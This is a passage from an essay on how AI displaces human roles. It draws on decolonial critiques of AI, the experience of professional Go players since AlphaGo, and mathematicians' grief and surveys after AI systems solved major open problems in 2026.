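Many writers on AI and colonialism would deny that everyone would share the loss. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, argue that AI mainly endangers people who are already vulnerable. They use the term "coloniality" for the patterns of power that survive after colonies become independent, and "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms continue them. They compare technology companies to the old imperial capitals, and the public and its organizations to a periphery with much less power.

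Shakir Mohamed and his co-authors give the example of a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted who would need help from how much the health system spent on each person's care. Spending is a poor measure of illness where some groups get less care than they need, so the program turned down Black patients more often than white ones, without anyone having to intend it. Mohamed and his co-authors also note that people in conflict zones in developing countries are the first to feel the risks of military AI, which early guidelines on AI ethics had overlooked. But they warn against dividing the world too neatly into the powerful and the oppressed.

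Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, goes further and treats "AI colonialism" as a continuation and intensification of historical colonialism. Companies extract data and minerals as empires extracted crops and metals, and the wealth collects in a few industrialized countries. Mollema thinks poorer countries are especially at risk, partly because they have weaker digital protections. He adds that rich countries also contain oppressed groups, so national borders do not simply separate winners from losers.

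Kiki King (2026) makes the case from an Indigenous point of view in *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, written for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, an organization led by Indigenous women in the San Francisco Bay Area. She sees a colonial pattern of infiltrating, occupying and exploiting repeated in data centers on Native land and in companies that collect Indigenous languages without asking. She cites a report that Amazon withdrew a questionable book on Plains Cree after critics said AI had produced it and its supposed author did not exist. For people trying to keep a language alive, a fake textbook is worse than none, because learners may not know enough to spot the mistakes.

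King's essay calls for people to stop using AI, and its figures for water use contradict one another, so it is a better guide to the argument than to the facts. She makes a point that the other writers mostly leave out. The most vulnerable will be harmed first, she writes, but even the most privileged will fall victim in the end, and AI colonialism is close to swallowing the whole working class. On her view, the loss could be unequal and still become universal. She also recalls a principle of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, an alliance of Native nations, that leaders should make decisions for the benefit of the next seven generations. Scheffler thinks that most people take those generations for granted.

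These writers mostly describe harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and badly paid work. That pattern doesn't prove that a later displacement would spare anyone. If AI systems came to run companies and governments without needing human owners or officials, today's winners could lose their influence too. But while some people own the systems and others depend on them, not everyone shares the loss, and the comparison with colonized peoples is closer than Scheffler's infertile world makes it seem. Those who lost their roles early would live beside people who had kept theirs. Any comfort in sharing the loss would come late, and the first to lose their roles might be peoples who had already lived through the colonial destruction of their cultures.

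If the loss were unequal rather than universal, people who still had influence could use it to help the others. Colonial history gives little reason to expect that they would do so soon. Denmark took decades to apologize to the women of Greenland, and the Wampanoag had to start reviving their language themselves. AI overtook all professional Go players, including the champions, so they came closer to sharing a loss equally.

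## Professional Go players ten years after AlphaGo

For ten years, professional Go players have worked alongside machines that play better than any of them. Nobody attacked them or took their property, and DeepMind, the Google company that built the first such machine, AlphaGo, meant them no harm. Before AlphaGo, many people still thought of Go as uniquely human, even though a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

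In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. The game is more than 2,500 years old, and each generation added to the principles it inherited. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes how players expressed their personalities in the first 50 moves, when the board was still nearly empty. Lee Sedol of South Korea, who learned the game from his father at five and turned professional at 12, liked provocative moves that invited chaos.

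DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, first learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players and then improved by playing against itself (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). In March 2016 Lee played it five times in Seoul for a million-dollar prize. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He won the fourth game but lost the match 4–1. More than 200 million people watched, according to *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis 2026).

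### What Lee Sedol lost

When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he told the news agency Yonhap that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Losing the chance to be the best may not fully explain why he quit, because a stronger opponent had once given him a reason to play. Early in his career, he looked up to the older champion Lee Chang-ho and wanted to beat him. In a 2020 television appearance, which Kim reported for Asia Economy in *Lee Sedol*, he called Lee Chang-ho "the AlphaGo of that time" and said he had never completely surpassed him.

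Lee Sedol told The New York Times in 2024 that losing to AI had meant "my entire world was collapsing" and that he retired because he no longer enjoyed the game (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*). He explained this more fully in the Korean newspaper Financial News in August 2026 (Yeon, 2026, *"I Too Lost My Job to AI"*). He had expected to inspire people by advancing the technique of Go and showing other players a way forward. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He had learned Go as an art, which he believed should have no correct answers, but players now study from what he called an answer sheet.

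This is close to what Lear described among the Crow. A player can still invent an opening, but anyone with a Go program can quickly check how much it weakens the player's position, so the invention no longer guides other players unless the program rates it well. In Dreyfus's terms, Lee's loss resembles devastation more than collapse, because he still admires the art he learned.

Lee does not seem to be in despair. He told Yeon that he would "of course" play AlphaGo again and considered it an honor to have been the first. Since retiring he has written books, designed board games and taught at a university. In *8 years later* (2024), written for Google's own blog, he was "quite optimistic" about AI. But seven years after he retired, he is still looking for a new main pursuit. The Korean broadcaster KBS has made a series about the search, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes high-rise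 windows and delivers yogurt drinks (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, The Korea Herald, 2026).

Lee Sedol's account is one person's, and journalists have asked him for it many times because he lost to AlphaGo. He was in his mid-thirties when he retired, and Ke Jie of China, a younger player, had ranked above him since before AlphaGo. Age and human rivals may have influenced his decision to retire more than he says.

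### The players who stayed

Ke Jie lost 3–0 to a stronger version of AlphaGo in 2017 and wept afterwards, but he kept playing. Lee Sedol's older brother also kept playing, and he trains with AI, as nearly every professional now does. Nobody forces them to, but a player who refused would lose to those who train with it. Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same of firms that refuse to use AI.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studies with a free program called KataGo for most of his waking hours before a match. It marks its preferred move with a blue spot but doesn't explain why. According to a 2022 analysis cited by MIT Technology Review, his moves match the AI's 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women, said she had to abandon everything she had learned before, because "the intuition I had built up over the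 years turned out to be wrong."

She also gained from AI. Players used to train by studying under top male players, and women had little access to those men's circles. Women can now train with AI at home. Kim checked the men's games with a program and learned that players who had seemed invincible make mistakes. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. AI weakened a human hierarchy, as steel axes did when Yir Yoront women no longer had to borrow axes from older men. Unlike the Urapmin, who came to judge themselves inferior, Kim grew more confident after measuring herself and her rivals by an outside standard.

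### Better openings and fewer styles

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published the best-known study of how AI changed human play, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by how far it left the player's chance of winning, as estimated by a Go program, below what the program's own choice would have given. Move quality rose significantly after programs stronger than any human appeared. Players also made more novel moves, meaning ones nobody had played before in the same sequence, and these moves became better on average.

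The measure is based on the machine's judgment, so players might score well by imitating the machine. But winners also score better than losers. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, found an average shortfall of 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers across nearly a million moves. The difference is small, but with so many moves it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

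It is less clear how much players understand. A competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show AI has had minimal effect on human performance. In a later essay, *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, the blogger argues that players have improved only before move 60, while they can still follow memorized sequences, and that they play no better than before after that point. But Scientific American reports that Minkyu Shin's team found memorization could not completely explain the improvement.

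*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a study of 749,190 moves by Choi, Kang and colleagues, supports part of the objection because it also found the largest gains early in the game. Better openings are still an improvement, even if players memorized them. But they don't show that players understand the AI's moves, and Nam Chi-hyung, a Korean professor of Go, says even top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind them.

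*The dual edges of AI* (2025), by the same team, measured the loss of variety in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players traditionally begin in the corners with standard patterns that give both sides a fair result. The study defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of those played. After a strong program became publicly available in 2017, their share rose to as much as 37 percent. One pattern that almost nobody had used before soon accounted for 18.7 percent.

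Novelty could rise while variety fell because a move no one had played before could appear in everyone's games a month later. The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of those that the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth. That year Ke Jie called the repeated openings "very tiring and painful to watch". The figures support his complaint about openings, but some style remains. Players now spend more of their time on the later stages of the game, where there are too many possible positions to memorize.

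Lee has come to see some good in the change. He told an audience in September 2026 that Go shows how quickly human ability rises when people study AI, and that Shin Jin-seo is as far above him as heaven is above earth (Jang, 2026, *The More You Use AI, the More New "Human Moves" Appear*, Financial News). He also hopes AI might help evenly matched people play a "masterpiece", a flawless game. None of these studies surveyed players on whether their work felt meaningful, so they can't show how many share his earlier sense of loss.

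### Why people still watch

Park Jeong-sang, a Go commentator, says games between AI programs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be thrilling. Fans enjoy mistakes, comebacks and the personalities of the players. The same happened in chess, where the yearly computer championship attracts a few hundred enthusiasts while human chess flourishes online. Spectators still care about a contest between two people when a machine could beat both, because they want to know who will win and how.

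Sponsors also pay for professional Go. In February 2026 Shin Jin-seo became the third South Korean to pass 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in career prize money, according to Asia Economy's *Politics as Solid as a Key Stone on the Go Board*. Choi and colleagues put leading players' yearly prize money at more than $100,000. New players are still joining the profession. In December 2025 nine-year-old Yu Ha-jun became South Korea's youngest professional ever, breaking a 63-year-old record (Financial News, *'9 Years, 6 Months'*, 2025).

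These figures describe champions and one prodigy, so they don't show whether an ordinary professional earns more or less than in 2015. Lee wrote on Google's blog that Go became even more popular in Korea after his match. But when the Korean government drew up a plan in 2021 to promote the game, people in their twenties and thirties made up only 9 percent of players, according to Asia Economy's *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized*. Young people may have been leaving the game long before AlphaGo.

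A match in July 2026 suggests that sponsors think people want to see a close contest between a human and a machine. A publisher of math textbooks and a business newspaper arranged three games between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo (Jeong, 2026, in Financial News's *Ten Years After AlphaGo, AI and Humans Meet Again*). Shin received a two-stone handicap, which the game designer Frank Lantz, in *Go Lives*, compares to an extra move at the start. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He had never beaten the program with two stones in training, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *The Third Go "Man vs. Machine" Match Begins*. He lost the first game and apologized for losing so easily, but won the next two, the last by eleven and a half points (Kwon, 2026, in Segye Ilbo's *Shin's Move Beyond AI*). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human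 to win series against advanced AI engine* called this an encouraging sign of human capabilities. KataGo is still stronger on equal terms, but the handicap made the contest exciting again.

Spectators also have to believe that a human is choosing the moves. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* describes AI use at an online Go school where its author began teaching in 2020. It estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game, although the school's league had no ratings or prizes. One in ten did so chronically. Some got stuck on a hard move and glanced at a program already running on another screen, while others wanted to protect their image. They typically felt that they were still in control and that the AI was only helping them express their own ideas.

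The essay is based on personal experience and isn't presented as rigorous. But if its estimates are roughly right, people may hand over to AI even an activity they do for its own sake, without financial competition pushing them to. Requiring cameras in important online tournaments stopped almost all cheating, although a determined cheat could have evaded them. A simple rule like this works only where people agree that using AI is cheating.

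### Work that people value for its results

Human mistakes can make a Go game a better story, but patients go to a doctor mainly to get well. If a machine diagnosed illnesses more accurately, few of them would prefer the doctor's diagnosis. Most paid work is like medicine in this respect, so the survival of professional Go is little reason to expect most jobs to survive. Some doctors might stay employed because patients like to talk to a person, but their job would then be to talk with patients rather than diagnose them.

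Research is also valued mostly for its results, and Lee's experience suggests what could happen to researchers. He wanted both to win games and to discover better ways to play that other professionals could use. AI took over much of the discovery, though people still compete. Lee says his work became meaningless because he lost his role in advancing the game. Shin Jin-seo values a different part of the work and finds meaning in playing "a kind of Go that tells a story that only a human can". Scientists have so far been able to use AI's results in their own work, and Hassabis reports that more than three million researchers use DeepMind's database of predicted protein structures. Those results help them only as long as the remaining steps of the research need people.

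Government is harder to classify. Citizens want good decisions, but many also want to be governed by people they can question and vote out, and better policies from a machine would not satisfy that wish. Elections are also contests, and they could keep attracting candidates and excited crowds after officials had handed the important decisions to AI, which could hide people's loss of influence.

Even if contests kept their appeal, they could not employ everyone. Go champions can earn a living because millions of people have incomes and free time, and because companies want those people's attention. The textbook publisher that sponsored Shin Jin-seo's match sells to students who still expect to need mathematics. If AI ran most companies and people had little to spend, human players might still fascinate one another, but they would need someone else to pay them.

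AI overtook Go players at the game of Go, but the society around them stayed human. Lee could move into television, lecturing and a university post because those fields still employed people, and because 200 million people had watched him lose. Less famous professionals would not get the same offers, and some may have quit without telling a journalist why. In 2026 AI began to overtake mathematicians too. They have a larger stake in results than Go players do, because other people use their theorems.

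## Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians long expected to stay ahead of computers. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that if machines took over much of their research, mathematicians would reclassify that work as "computation" and move on to something harder, as they had before.

In 2026 AI moved too fast for that. Christina Pagel (2026) recounts the year in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* In May an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open for 80 years. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize.

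On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and soon withdrew three proofs. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) that one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, recalled in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he woke up on the last day of a holiday in China and found almost all of his field's major open problems on the list.

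On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers and probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, which he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked it, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 claimed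 as solved in 2026, all with AI.

### What mathematicians say they have lost

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said he cried on the night of the October release and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician and author at Cornell University, had also cried while talking to a reporter. Derek Thompson (2026) quotes both men in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* and asks whether they were crying over more than hurt pride. The answer depends on what they miss, and mathematicians miss several different things.

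Some mathematicians miss the chance to be the first to discover something. Kirwin Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, writes as a beginner for whom discovery is a way to encounter the divine. Even learning an old theorem feels this way to Hampshire, because someone once discovered it. Hampshire compares telling mathematicians that they can still admire and teach what AI finds to forbidding a novelist to write but allowing comments on other people's books. Not everyone feels this loss. One young mathematician, who "just wanted to know", said that pushing the frontier forward had been exciting but never the main point.

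Others miss being needed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that if he ever proves another theorem, he doesn't expect it to be "because I'm actually needed to prove it" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). Lee Sedol described a similar loss when he could no longer show other Go players a way forward. But people still had a part in the year's most famous result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Leo Torres's 2026 digest of first reactions, reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

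Strogatz's grief has more to do with other people. He told Thompson about a letter in which Archimedes predicted that later discoverers would add to his theorems. Strogatz feels as if Archimedes had written to him, and his voice broke as he talked about it. To Strogatz, a machine's proof doesn't answer the letter, even though it adds a theorem. Scheffler thought that people value their projects as part of a chain of generations, and Strogatz seems to feel this about mathematics, even though humanity is in no danger of dying out for lack of children.

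Pagel worries about understanding. Hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so mathematicians mainly wanted a proof for the new ideas it would contain. These ideas are probably somewhere in the 17 million lines, but no human has read them all. Alpöge estimates that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze gave a smaller example involving elliptic curves, a type of equation. Mathematicians rank these curves by how many independent solutions they have. The two people who found a curve of rank 29 gave a geometric explanation. Newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't *learn* anything really".

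Strictly speaking, nobody has lost any understanding yet, since nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before. The loss would come later, if people stopped learning to follow such proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who attended a meeting at OpenAI's offices in August, saw a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

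Kevin Buzzard, a British mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, looks at the same events and wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. His reason can't be that AI has left his own work alone, because a month earlier he had announced that Anthropic had beaten him to a goal of his own, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he sorts his less cheerful colleagues by four of the five stages in a well-known model of grief:

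| Stage | Buzzard's example |
|---|---|
| Denial | The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work |
| Anger | Blog posts by Vlad Lazic and others |
| Bargaining | A group of senior mathematicians who asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and to help pay for human understanding of the results |
| Depression | A doctoral student who wondered what the point was after ChatGPT proved a step that had defeated them |

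Buzzard says he doesn't mean this as criticism and that some of these people would deny they are grieving. They would have a point. Scholze, who belongs to the association and refuses to use AI, knows well what it can do. A demand that a company change its behavior may be right or wrong whatever the mood of the person making it, and calling it a stage of grief suggests that the person will get over it.

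### A survey of young mathematicians

Established professors will probably keep their salaries, so AI mainly threatens the livelihoods of people who don't yet have a permanent job. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 of them from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who do research on short contracts after a doctorate. Most of the figures in this table come from Alberto Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

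| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to stay in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months ago? | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Will AI affect your chance of a tenure-track job, which can become permanent? | 76% harder to get | 7% easier |
| Has AI changed your motivation to do research? | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Do you enjoy using AI for research? | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

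Brandenberger and her colleagues, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, call their survey an informal temperature check. They spread it through email lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. The survey opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and nearly all the responses came before the October release. Academic jobs in mathematics were already scarce, and nobody had asked the same people these questions a year earlier. Feeling less likely to stay also doesn't mean that someone has left. But even if the true share were half as large, a third of these young mathematicians would have become less likely to stay.

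Their written answers help explain the numbers. One pointed out that a university could give a professor $2,000 worth of computing instead of paying a postdoc $40,000 a year. An administrator might reason roughly this way, since Leech and colleagues very loosely estimate that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Another asked how a hiring committee would know that an applicant was smart if AI could replicate the applicant's papers. A third wrote that the economy of "theorem credits" no longer made sense. A published theorem used to count as evidence of talent, much as planting a stick in the ground once counted as bravery among the Crow, and young mathematicians are losing this standard before they have had a chance to meet it.

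Some mathematicians have also become more secretive. Several respondents had stopped sharing unfinished work, or were considering it, because anyone who heard about a problem could give it to an AI system. One research group presented its work in progress to a visiting student, who then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Dave Anderson (2026) compares publishing a list of open problems to painting a bullseye on one's field. Mathematicians used to publish such lists to invite others into their field. If they stop, they will lose part of the conversation that Strogatz values, partly because of their own caution.

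By contrast, Matt Baker, a professor with a secure job, writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that AI is a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career" and has helped him understand ideas that interest him. A survey respondent complained that tenured professors who praise mathematical understanding do nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety. In late October, Mark Hagen began asking mathematicians how their views depend on their position and finances (*Informal questionnaire for researchers*, 2026), though he says his questionnaire won't be rigorous either.

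### Does the language of conquest fit?

Strogatz told Thompson that colleagues describe AI companies as "strip-mining our subject" and "nuking the landscape". Terence Tao (2026), perhaps the most famous living mathematician, wrote more calmly on social media that people are now mining good open problems without renewing them. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few problems teach their solvers anything. Tao compared this to a country surrounded by an ocean running short of drinking water.

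A company that publishes a proof leaves the theorem for everyone to use, whereas a coal company takes the coal away and sells it. The comparison with mining is still partly right, because the company uses up the chance to find the first proof. When hide hunters killed the bison, the Plains peoples lost both the hunt and the food. Mathematicians lose the search for a proof but can still use the result. That is a loss for those who loved the search, and it threatens their living if universities pay only those who produce new results.

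In other respects mathematicians are much less like colonized peoples. Nobody has used force against them. Quanta Magazine calls September's news "almost violent", referring to how sudden it felt.

Mathematicians have also had little taken from them so far. Most still have their jobs, and the fears about funding are about the future. Their clearest complaint about taking is that AI companies train on their papers. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians quoted by Proofs and Prompts, objects that these companies built valuable models on reasoning that mathematicians had made available for free. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, by Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), says that nobody should use such material as training data without consent. Unlike the Northern Cheyenne, who lost their cattle, an author still has the paper after a company trains on it, though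 the company may well have wronged the author.

People disagree about whether mathematicians are held in contempt. Strogatz said that people deride them as "guild protectors" and tell them to suck it up. When the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release by saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", many people mocked the sentence online. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thought it deserved some of the mockery. He imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy answering a letter from Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian genius, by asking who had told him to prove all those strange identities. But Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. The mockery is unpleasant, but it is very different from a colonial government outlawing a people's ceremonies.

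A few mathematicians have started to look down on their own work, as the Urapmin did. One respondent felt that AI had "cheapened" the papers they had spent countless hours on. Another felt insulted when professors gave them AI-generated proofs to check, because it turned them from a collaborator into a machine's checker. Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, recalls fellow students who gave up the dream of research because others understood new ideas much faster. Now, he writes, all mathematicians will learn what it is like to be unable to keep up. He calls this a time for humility. Humility is gentler than contempt, but many of the students he remembers gave up mathematics without being forced to.

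Mathematicians had little chance to consent to the change. Wu had expected AI to solve his field's problems, but perhaps a year later than it did. Physics World reported that Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa, speaking at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a meeting of prizewinners and young researchers, warned that changes may happen by default, before anyone asks whether people want them. Still, many mathematicians use AI by choice, and some work for AI companies. One survey respondent would prefer never to use it but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who did. The respondent would happily follow a rule that limited everyone's use, like a household in the village example that would give up the new tool if all the others did.

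It isn't obvious that anyone needed mathematicians' permission, though, because an open problem belongs to nobody and a rival could always have solved it first. The companies' conduct is easier to criticize. Wilton complains that OpenAI named no authors, bypassed the journals and didn't explain how it had chosen its problems. OpenAI could have published the same theorems with more care for the people who had to absorb them.

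Mathematicians are also one profession in a world that people still run. They can change careers, appeal to universities and governments, and find sympathetic journalists. Andrew Sutherland of MIT says in Joseph Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians may be "the canary in the coal mine" for other professions. If he is right, these options will shrink. One survey respondent's only argument for studying mathematics was that no other degree seemed safer from AI.

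### Grief and despair

Mathematicians have grieved in 2026 although nobody attacked them and few have become poorer so far. People can therefore mourn work that AI takes over even when they are safe and still paid. This is stronger evidence than Lee Sedol's retirement because it involves more people, many of whom had never hoped to be the best.

Grief differs from despair, though, because people grieve for something they still love and can be happy in the same week. Strogatz is exhilarated on some days. A researcher writing in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) feels the same excitement and grief as colleagues. David Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he had long thought mathematicians give too much credit for theorems and too little for good definitions. He felt vindicated when AI made theorems easy to produce, but also worried and sad. One survey respondent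 expects many colleagues to work through their grief and feel better with time.

After only a few months, it is too early to know whether anyone's hopelessness will last. Nobody has published figures on depression or suicide among mathematicians since the summer. One respondent wrote that worries about the field were "genuinely affecting my mental health". Hampshire comes closest to despair, in an essay describing a spiritual crisis, days of "screaming internally" and thoughts about suicide. Hampshire published it in July, after about a week of news, and stressed that the worst might never happen. The essay is alarming, but one person's testimony doesn't show how common such feelings are.

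The public record probably exaggerates the grief, because a Fields medalist in tears is more likely to make the news than a lecturer with mixed feelings. Coda Story did report on one such lecturer, Miek Messerschmidt of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, who had been stuck on a problem that Claude solved in half an hour. He was disconcerted by its speed, but also relieved that he could leave a dead end.

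Several respondents feared that AI would kill everyone, so some of the distress may not be about mathematics. One sympathized with anxious colleagues but compared them to a dinosaur worrying that the incoming meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach. Someone with this fear might well lose interest in a ten-year research project even if AI were bad at proofs.

The case is also weak evidence about gradual displacement, because the change was so sudden. Among the peoples who lived off the bison, those who lost the animals slowly seem to have fared better, and mathematicians might have too if the same results had arrived over thirty years. Older professors would have retired, and students would have known what they were choosing. One profession's grief also can't show how people would feel if everyone lost their work, since mathematicians still have neighbors whose work is needed.

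### How human mathematics could continue

The most popular proposal is to value understanding more than theorems. Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks anxious mathematicians are mistaken about what they are losing. In his view, the real product of their work was always human understanding, and theorems and proofs were by-products. Skeptics on social media reply that mathematicians changed their standards once AI could prove hard theorems. Buzzard considers this unfair, because the results that win prizes have long been those that also bring new understanding. He cites a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston made the same case.

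Brandenberger and colleagues asked about one version of this future, in which people mainly do "proof digestion". This term covers all the work, such as talks, surveys and textbooks, that helps mathematicians deeply understand a proof after a computer has verified it. Several respondents disliked the idea. One doubted that anyone would pay for such work on a large scale and noted that the idea's supporters mostly have tenure. Another rejected the term itself as AI companies' vocabulary.

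AI may also be good at explaining proofs. On November 21, a day after Alpöge's announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof, and a day later it had grown to 265 pages. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, as he explains on his page about the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The guide is far from finished, since it still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. But no team of people could have produced such a draft in two days. If explanations become as easy to produce as theorems, universities will have no more reason to pay people for explanations than for theorems.

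Nobody can understand an explanation for someone else, so understanding could survive as something people do for its own sake, like amateur piano playing, even if it no longer earns anyone a salary. But people may find it difficult to acquire. Anderson writes that mathematicians need many frustrating hours of bad guesses before things make sense. One respondent compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which people can cross without ever touching the valley below. Another had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found that each time made it harder to work through the next one alone.

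Teaching jobs seem safer, but there may be fewer of them too. Universities employ many mathematicians because other subjects require their courses, and they may need fewer if engineers leave their calculations to AI. Some respondents still hope that universities will finally hire people for how well they explain things. Teaching also depends on students wanting to learn, and Henry Bradford, who also wrote to Proofs and Prompts, worries that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years mastering the craft.

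Mathematicians could also concentrate on choosing good questions. Nicholas Williams noted on the same site that besides solving problems from the literature, they have to work out what the good conjectures should be. If Tao is right that fruitful problems are scarce, people who can find them will be valuable for a while. One respondent now uses AI for details and spends more time on the big picture and on formulating problems, but expects to lose this advantage too within a year or two. People could still choose questions because the answers matter to them, as long as they didn't need to choose better than a machine.

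The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed, takes a more political approach. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, give credit only to humans and consider whether their values are worth a delay in results. It also calls for public research laboratories that are independent of industry. These measures could protect students who don't want to use AI, or can't afford to, from having to compete with those who do. But they bind only people who accept them, and the working group admits that mathematicians have no recognized say in corporate decisions.

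The declaration also became outdated quickly. It was finished in May 2026, when it could still warn governments not to believe the hype about what AI can do. Hampshire calls it "a well-muffled scream" because it deals with credit, consent and peer review but leaves out the experience of discovery. Rules about authorship can't restore that experience. At most, they can slow the change and give mathematicians more say in it.

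The Association for Human Mathematics goes further and offers members an "AI-free" option, under which they use no AI in their research. This resembles The Point's proposal for places without AI. Members can still discover things for themselves, provided they don't mind that an AI may already have found the same results. However, they will need students, and most of the young mathematicians in the survey had become less likely to stay.
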